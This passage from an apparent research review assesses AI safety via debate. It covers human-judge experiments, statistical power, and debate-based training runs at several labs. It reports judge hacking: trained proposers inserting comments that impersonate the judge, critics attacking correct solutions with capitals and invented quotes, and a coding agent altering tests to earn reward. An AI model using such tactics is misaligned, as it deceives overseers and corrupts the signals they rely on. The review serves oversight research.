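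Verified quotations supply much of that information. In the 2022 study with single arguments, the excerpts helped judges, but adding the arguments didn't help them further. Khan's team found a similar pattern when it varied what a model judge could see. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone, because any free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Among the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge would have no way of knowing.

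Judges did better with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%), so the amount quoted doesn't explain debate's advantage. Consultants benefited from choosing what to leave out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence.

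The debaters' skill also mattered. The NYU team ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who did better when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled judges 40% of the time. Khan's team got better debates from a newer model that chose among 16 drafts, and found that human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated.

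The honest side had missed its best evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict in Michael and colleagues' study, and in 67% of those in Khan and colleagues' study. More capable debaters should make this mistake less often, although they may also lie better.

The evidence on debate length and judge interaction is less clear. The NYU team thought it helped that debates had no fixed end and that judges could ask questions. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in its debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. But Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or only read the transcript, and extra rounds did not help Khan's model judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) likewise found that model judges were as accurate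 after one round as after two. Further rounds may add little when a quotation can settle the question.

The choice of baseline also makes debate look better. A consultant who must lie half of the time is a worst case, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, and a real AI adviser might be right much more often. The ten-point advantage therefore measures how much adding an opponent helps when the adviser lies half of the time, not how much debate would improve on a mostly honest assistant.

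### Judges with opinions of their own

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, people who supervise AI will often already have opinions about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks filter the air less well than surgical ones. They screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judges could question them. The same people also judged consultancies, in which a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes apiece.

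| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's headline improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by seven points, and consultancy lowered it by about the same amount. Sceptical judges also gained seven points from debate, but the difference from consultancy was too small to be significant. Debate's protection against bad advice is more striking. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 23% of consultancies and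 9% of debates.

Even so, judges who had heard both sides and could see the citations were wrong in three cases out of ten. The claims and debaters differed from those in the story studies, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the 84% and 88% accuracy in those studies doesn't hold for human judges in general.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about ten technologies that most people know little about. The team arranged for about half of the judges in each experiment to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted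 an existing market. Each judge then read one debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side and no hidden text.

In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 afterwards. With 92 judges, the margin of error around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, so final accuracy was not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and its accuracy would have moved towards 50% if some judges had just guessed again. The groups finished nine points apart, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The study therefore gives some evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, but only weak evidence that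 people's beliefs are reliable afterwards.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether discussion among judges helps, a question that UK AISI had listed as open. Groups of two to four judges talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 63%. Combining separate verdicts worked better, with votes weighted by confidence right 65.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 45.8% before it. UK AISI's Alignment Project did not fund this work, and it does not seem to have led to a published debate study with human judges by December 2026.

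### Judges and persuasive style

A judge without strong opinions may still respond to how a debater writes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four manipulative styles, sometimes for the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes for the other side. One style padded the speech, another used professional-sounding jargon, a third contained logical fallacies, and the last was meant to anchor the judge to information from early in the debate. This gave 64 altered debates and four unaltered ones. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

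The rewritten side's chance of winning rose by 8.6 percentage points on average, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. In an evenly balanced case, this would raise its chance from 50% to nearly 59%. The estimates for the separate styles were between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone because each style was used in only a quarter of the altered debates.

This looks like a weakness that debaters would learn to exploit in training, since the style helps them whether or not they are right. Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. The team kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. It also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out that an argument was padded or fallacious. The study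 did not include debates in which both sides used these styles, where the effects might partly cancel out.

### Whether a hidden flaw could have arisen

An obfuscated argument works only if the honest debater can't find the flaw, which was hardly possible in the two 2022 studies. Writers had only a few hundred characters, and everyone could see the story that settled the question. In the study with single arguments, writers didn't have to answer the other side, so they never had to find a flaw in its case.

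The studies with hidden stories gave debaters more room to argue, but the honest debater still had the whole text and could check any misdescription of the plot against it. To avoid questions that a single quotation could settle, the NYU team chose ones that readers said required more than a sentence or two of context. Even so, the two sides together quoted an average of less than 1,000 characters from a story of 27,700. The debates did not have to involve long chains of reasoning, and Michael and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their setting, though they add that harder questions might change this.

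The rules of these debates also differed from those of the physics trials. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the approach that Anthropic and NYU shared, in which the judge considers the entire argument without narrowing it to one disputed claim. The honest debater therefore never has to guess which branch of an argument tree contains the mistake. Bowman's option of leaving a debate undecided was also a deliberate precaution against obfuscation.

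The error analyses give a rough idea of how rarely anything similar occurred. Both teams' closest category to obfuscation was a label for debates that even an attentive judge would find hard to follow. Michael and colleagues applied it to 4% of the debates with wrong verdicts, or one of the 154 debates overall. Khan and colleagues applied it to 9% of wrong verdicts, or about five of nearly 500 verdicts in total. These counts are only suggestive, because a debate can be confusing without containing an obfuscated argument, and a good obfuscated argument may look clear.

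The newer studies left little more room for hidden flaws than the earlier ones did. In Rahman's study, both debaters had access to the scientific sources, and the truth of a claim about masks depended on what the research had found. Carro's debaters had 300 words each, and Carro and colleagues say their task was hard because it required specialised knowledge, not many steps of reasoning. Liu's team deliberately inserted faulty reasoning, but they used well-known fallacies such as the straw man and the false dilemma, which an opponent could have pointed out if the design had allowed a reply.

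Computer code would be a better place to look, because a program can contain a bug that neither debater can find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that David Rein tried this in 2024 with AI debaters and human judges who had never programmed, and that the findings were mostly negative. The paper gives no reason for this. The judges may have been unable to follow the arguments, the debaters may have been too weak, or the honest side may have failed to locate real flaws, and each would call for a different remedy.

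The positive results are good evidence that an opponent stops an adviser from hiding facts that both of them know, at least when the judge can verify a quotation. They provide little evidence about whether an opponent can counter an argument whose flaw nobody knows, because that is a different tactic. Khan's team selected the most persuasive drafts, but none of the positive studies trained a debater over thousands of games to find what human judges fall for. Michael and colleagues concede that their students may have missed a winning dishonest strategy or given up on one too early.

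### How many debates a test would need

Suppose researchers wanted to find out whether obfuscation lowers the accuracy of human judges, and ran two sets of debates, one with ordinary dishonest arguments and one in which the dishonest side was free to hide flaws. Suppose also that accuracy is 84% in the first set, as in the NYU study, and 79% in the second. By the usual convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of debates required in each set is approximately

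n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.79 × 0.21) / (0.84 − 0.79)² ≈ 940

The values in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. The second bracket measures how much individual verdicts vary. The last term is the square of the difference, so halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of debates needed.

The two sets need about 1,880 debates in total. The NYU team took about seven months to collect 413 debates and consultancies. At that pace, this experiment would take more than two and a half years. The table shows what the existing studies could have detected if each had run a second set of debates as large as its first.

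| Study | Verdicts in one condition | Smallest drop from 84% it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single arguments | about 4,400 | 2 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448 | 7 points |
| Khan and colleagues | about 240 | 10 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 154 | 13 points |
| Carro and colleagues | about 92 | 17 points |

The only study large enough to detect a five-point drop used a format that did not allow for obfuscation. The NYU study, which had the most skilled human debaters, would have had about a 20% chance of detecting such a drop. These figures overstate the chance of detection because they treat every verdict as independent. Khan's judges gave about five verdicts per question in each format, and a debate that misleads one judge will probably mislead others. In that case, the number of separate questions, which was only 47, matters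 more than the number of verdicts.

If the effect is about this size, Irving is therefore right that experiments since 2020 have lacked the statistical power to detect the problem, among the studies where it could have occurred. Carro's team published a power calculation and found that it needed at least 200 people. But the team assumed an effect that is medium-sized by the standards of psychology, which would be a gap of about 25 percentage points between two groups of judges with accuracy near 50%.

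A five-point drop in average accuracy could also hide a serious failure. Suppose a successful obfuscated argument lowers the judge's accuracy from 84% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. If one debate in seven contains such an argument, the average falls to 79%. Researchers who let debaters argue as they please would be looking for a large effect in a small share of their data. If they gave the dishonest side a well-made obfuscated argument in every debate of the second set, they could detect the same failure with only about 30 debates per set, though preparing the arguments would take most of the work.

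The stricter standard that Barnes prefers would allow an even smaller study, with no comparison group. Researchers could choose 20 hard questions, give the dishonest side as long as it needs to prepare, and accept the protocol only if judges get at most one question wrong. A protocol that is right 99% of the time would pass 98% of the time, one that is right 84% of the time would pass 15% of the time, and one that is right 79% of the time would pass 6% of the time. Twenty debates are too few to distinguish 84% from 79%, but the test would usually reject both protocols.

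The two designs could take the same total judging time. At 11 minutes per session, as in Rahman's study, 1,880 verdicts take as long as 20 debates of about 17 hours each, which is enough time for a judge to work through an argument with dozens of steps. The dishonest debaters would also need practice at hiding flaws, which none of the studies since 2020 gave them.

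## The case for training models by debate, and its results

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team at Google DeepMind has made the most direct case for training capable models by debate. Two newer groups, Arcadia Alignment and Palaestra Research, are running cheaper experiments to prepare for such training.

Debate is meant as a training method, but in most experiments with AI debaters, researchers have instructed models to debate without training them to do it. These experiments cannot reveal reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn rewards without doing the task well. If the reward comes from a judge, the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which is called judge hacking.

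Brown-Cohen and Kenton also expect AI models to do the judging in real training. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and people cannot read that fast enough. One small training run in 2026 used 512 short debates at each of about 100 steps, for an estimated $250. Human judges would have needed about 9,400 hours at 11 minutes per debate, the pace in Rahman's study. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would rather have people write the debate rules, audit the results and then revise the rules.

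They doubt that a better judge would be enough. They hypothesise that a model trained intensively against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something counteracts this. In debate, the critic is supposed to do so, and it improves along with the proposer. Their main goal is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour by mistake. For example, a coding agent might earn a reward by altering the tests its program has to pass. If this happens often, the agent may learn a general habit of disregarding what users want.

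### Early experiments with model judges

In an early attempt, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories the judge could not see. Training the judge as well raised its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. However, judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were more skilled.

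A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did find such a link. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates about the same kind of stories, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, and these quotes helped the judge more than their rebuttals did. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two opposing consultants who had not seen each other's arguments.

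Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, without training the models to debate. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and otherwise helped little or not at all. In another version, the AI chose which answer to defend. When it chose a wrong answer, the judge was much less likely to accept it in a debate than in a consultancy, which is the result most relevant to training. Kenton and colleagues named self-play training as a next step.

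Others have since used debate verdicts as training data. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) fine-tuned two expert models on a weaker model's judgments of the experts' debates, and report that the experts learned from those judgments.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reported results from training a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

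The same model wrote a solution as proposer and argued as critic that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. For comparison, the team also trained a model using the true answers to set its reward. The other runs used true answers only to measure progress.

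| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the baseline and training on true answers, or about 45% of the gap. That percentage is imprecise, partly because there was only one run with true answers, and the uncertainty in that run alone gives a range of about 35% to 65%. The paper also reports a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but describes this figure as overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

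After its peak, the baseline's accuracy fell as training continued, while the judge's approval kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This difference matters more than the peaks themselves because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

To track judge hacking, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

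MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP incorrect ones, and rejects TN incorrect solutions and FN correct ones. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the proposer then learns to sound more convincing without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 27 incorrect ones. The proposer's average reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.96, but the coefficient would fall to 0.20.

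In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. The proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The proposer did not learn to impersonate the judge or an opponent, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

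In a further experiment, the team used only a fifth of the training problems. What the model learned from true answers then carried over much less well to new problems, but what it learned about pleasing the judge carried over almost as well as before. The team suggests that judge hacking spreads so easily because a judge may have the same weakness on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

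The runs also offer some evidence on the theorists' worry that training may never settle. The team tested proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the run, neither side was clearly improving, and they did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies. But the critics came from nearby points in the same run, so the test could not reveal a winning strategy that neither side had discovered.

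### Critics that hack the judge

These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The final runs penalised critics for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits worked about equally well. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

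Even with the limits, the critics mixed real gaps in solutions with quibbles about the wording of problems, and used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. A critic prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. The reward also overrode bad instructions, so proposers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly. The paper notes that this is only a mild test, because a bad goal learned in training might be harder to correct than one given in a prompt.

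Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The theorists' goal is more demanding because they want both debaters to be honest.

In July 2026 a team that included Pfau reported similar behaviour from weaker models. It trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposals became more accurate than those from a proposer without an opponent, though this comparison used only one run of each kind. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. When the critic had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, after the proposer's last chance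 to reply. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this set-up less realistic than their own. The model could already solve most of the problems, and they think the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason.

Proposals could improve while the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem, and the proposer can learn as long as correct attempts receive more reward on average than incorrect ones. If the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average. The judge can therefore be wrong most of the time and still train the proposer to produce correct solutions. This stops working when the critic wins every debate, because all the proposer's attempts then receive the same reward.

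The Google DeepMind team also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. This judge believed critics who invented quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply to the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the ordinary judge with a single critique. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge.

### Whether the critic needs training

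Training runs are expensive to repeat, so Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. That came to about 52,500 texts and roughly $500 per question. A weaker model then scored every combination. The researchers varied how strictly they selected among these texts and left the debaters unchanged.

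The method is called best-of-N selection. Draw n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keep the one with the highest score. The solution in place r, counting up from the lowest score, then has this chance of being selected:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen if n is 1, 18% if n is 10 and 33% if n is 20. A higher n therefore simulates more training. The researchers can raise n for the proposer, the critic or both.

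The questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. When the researchers selected solutions by the judge's score alone, stricter selection made the programming solutions less accurate, which is a sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic corrected this. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques worked no better overall than choosing one at random. Arcadia calls this result inconclusive, because the questions may have been too easy or the selection too mild for a better critic to matter.

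The Google DeepMind team, by contrast, concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, because preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because a proposer can learn tricks that work on a fixed critic over a long training run, whereas best-of-N can select only from answers the untrained model already writes.

One of Arcadia's examples also suggests that a judge may not check a critique carefully. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network with several arms. For two arms of length one, the proposer's program gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. With a stronger critique that gave 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right number is 5, because the first step reaches one end and reaching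 the other takes four more on average. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, but it relied on a critique that had also miscalculated the number.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), from Palaestra, examines which judges can make use of a critic. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, without any training. The stronger model in each pair acted as proposer and critic, and the weaker one as judge. Unlike the critics in the training runs, this critic could agree with the proposer.

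Judges were scored by macro-F1, which measures performance on correct and incorrect solutions separately and averages the two. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. One judge approved every solution from a consultant who was right 60.8% of the time, which gave it an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that debate helped and failed for the other two. But those three pairs were also the most capable, so the study cannot separate the effect of the conditions from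 that of general ability.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added mathematics and found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight comparisons. In training, however, the alternative to debate is usually a judge who reads only the solution. Debate clearly beat that baseline in only four of the eight comparisons, by 5 to 19 points. In the fifth comparison where debate had beaten consultancy, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and the solution alone scored 0.750. Consultancy had done worse there because the consultant's extra arguments misled the judge.

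Elasky and colleagues suspect that even the successful judges mostly just accepted the critic's verdict. The judge in their stronger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.88 on problems where the critic was right and 0.47 where it was wrong, although problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. One commenter objected that this was a grader with extra help rather than an adversarial debate. The objection matters for training because a judge that does well by trusting an honest critic is likely to do badly once the critic learns from its rewards to attack everything.

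### An attempt to train with prover-estimator debate

All these training runs used simple debates, without the recursion that the theorems rely on. In June 2026, Guan and Hou published what they describe as the first complete attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models debated questions about long stories, and a more capable model replaced the human judge.

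Training the models by debate didn't work. According to Guan and Hou, the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that the agents developed degenerate strategies because the prover probably learned very little of any kind. This is simpler than their own explanation, which is a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and the way neural networks learn. The prover barely changed from its starting point during training. Guan and Hou updated it only once every five rounds, or at most 20 times in a run of 100 rounds. Running 120 rounds with the 8-billion-parameter model took four days.

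Guan and Hou also departed from the theorists' protocol by training the estimator on the stronger model's verdicts about its subclaims, not on the game's rewards. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the protocol would work with capable models. But it does show that a proof about equilibrium doesn't make the equilibrium easy to reach, even when the estimator gets more help than the theory allows. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator by itself on subclaims with reliably known answers before letting the two sides compete.

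### Faults in the rules, the judge and the training

Critics attack correct solutions mainly because of the rules. The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and it can adapt its attack to a solution that the proposer can no longer change. A stronger judge slowed this behaviour in the Qwen runs but did not prevent it. Pfau's team suggested penalising the critic for objections that the proposer can show are baseless, or having both sides make closing statements at the same time.

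When capital letters and sheer length win debates, the judge has a weakness. Limiting arguments to 150 words changes the rules to compensate, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. The judge can also be too hard to persuade. The Google DeepMind team's critic learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers do not know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

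Guan and Hou's failure was mainly a training failure, since their models were weak and had few updates. The Google DeepMind team also found training difficult, and cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player game stable. That difficulty still cannot explain why accuracy levelled off below what training on true answers achieved.

### Short problems and findable mistakes

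None of these experiments tested obfuscated arguments as Barnes and Christiano described them. Solutions to competition problems are short enough for a critic to recheck every step, and the judge at Google DeepMind could solve two thirds of the problems without help. The debates also lacked recursion, so critics never had to guess which branch of an argument contained the flaw. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a faulty argument for a correct answer counted as a success. Guan and Hou did use recursion, but kept the argument trees shallow, included no deliberately hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation.

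When the critics claimed that a correct solution had an irrefutable flaw, they acted much like the dishonest debater in the other half of the 2020 problem, who defeats a sound argument by insisting that it contains a hidden mistake. Judges believed the critics even on short problems, where they could have checked the solution themselves.

The closest example of a flaw that nobody could pin down came from one of Arcadia's programming problems. The program looked for the cheapest combination of machines, using a shortcut that is reliable only if the total cost falls steadily and then rises. Because machines come in whole numbers, the cost moves in steps and the shortcut can miss the best answer. The strongest critique described this weakness but included no input that made the program fail, and the program gave the right answer in both of the critique's worked examples. On this question, selecting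 stronger critiques lowered the proposer's accuracy.

Researchers could build a proper test of the obfuscated arguments problem from cases like this one. They would collect programs that fail a hidden test in ways trained critics cannot demonstrate, and pair them with correct programs that look just as suspicious. If judges could not tell the two apart after a debate, the experiment would reproduce the problem in a setting where the experimenters know the answer. Arcadia plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting problems into simpler subclaims, which would bring its experiments closer to the theory.

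### Model judges and human judges

A model judge may not fail in the same ways as a person. Carro and colleagues had models judge debates from the same set they had used with people. Debate had made the people more accurate, but its effect on the models varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

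People and models are hard to compare here because the models started with far more correct answers, so their scores had further to fall. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed some models to hold the false beliefs that misled people. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% correct answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. This comparison is still not fair, because a model that keeps the false belief may just be following instructions. The experiments show that results from one judge are a poor guide to how another will behave, but they don't establish that people are better judges than models.

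Some tricks, such as including fake comments from the judge in a solution, probably work only on models. Others may also work on people, since padding and jargon swayed Liu's participants too. Arnesen and colleagues found some evidence that debate teaches arguments that are persuasive in general. They measured how often debaters and consultants at different stages of training won with the judge used in training and with a different judge. The correlation between the two win rates was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. However, both judges were versions of GPT-4, so this does not show that the arguments would also persuade people.

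If companies use model judges in real training, the weaknesses of models matter most. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that a person overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. None of the training studies reports showing its trained debates to human judges. This would take fairly little time, because a competition solution and a 150-word critique take only minutes to read. Researchers could show people debates from several points in a training run and see whether human accuracy falls when the model judge's does.
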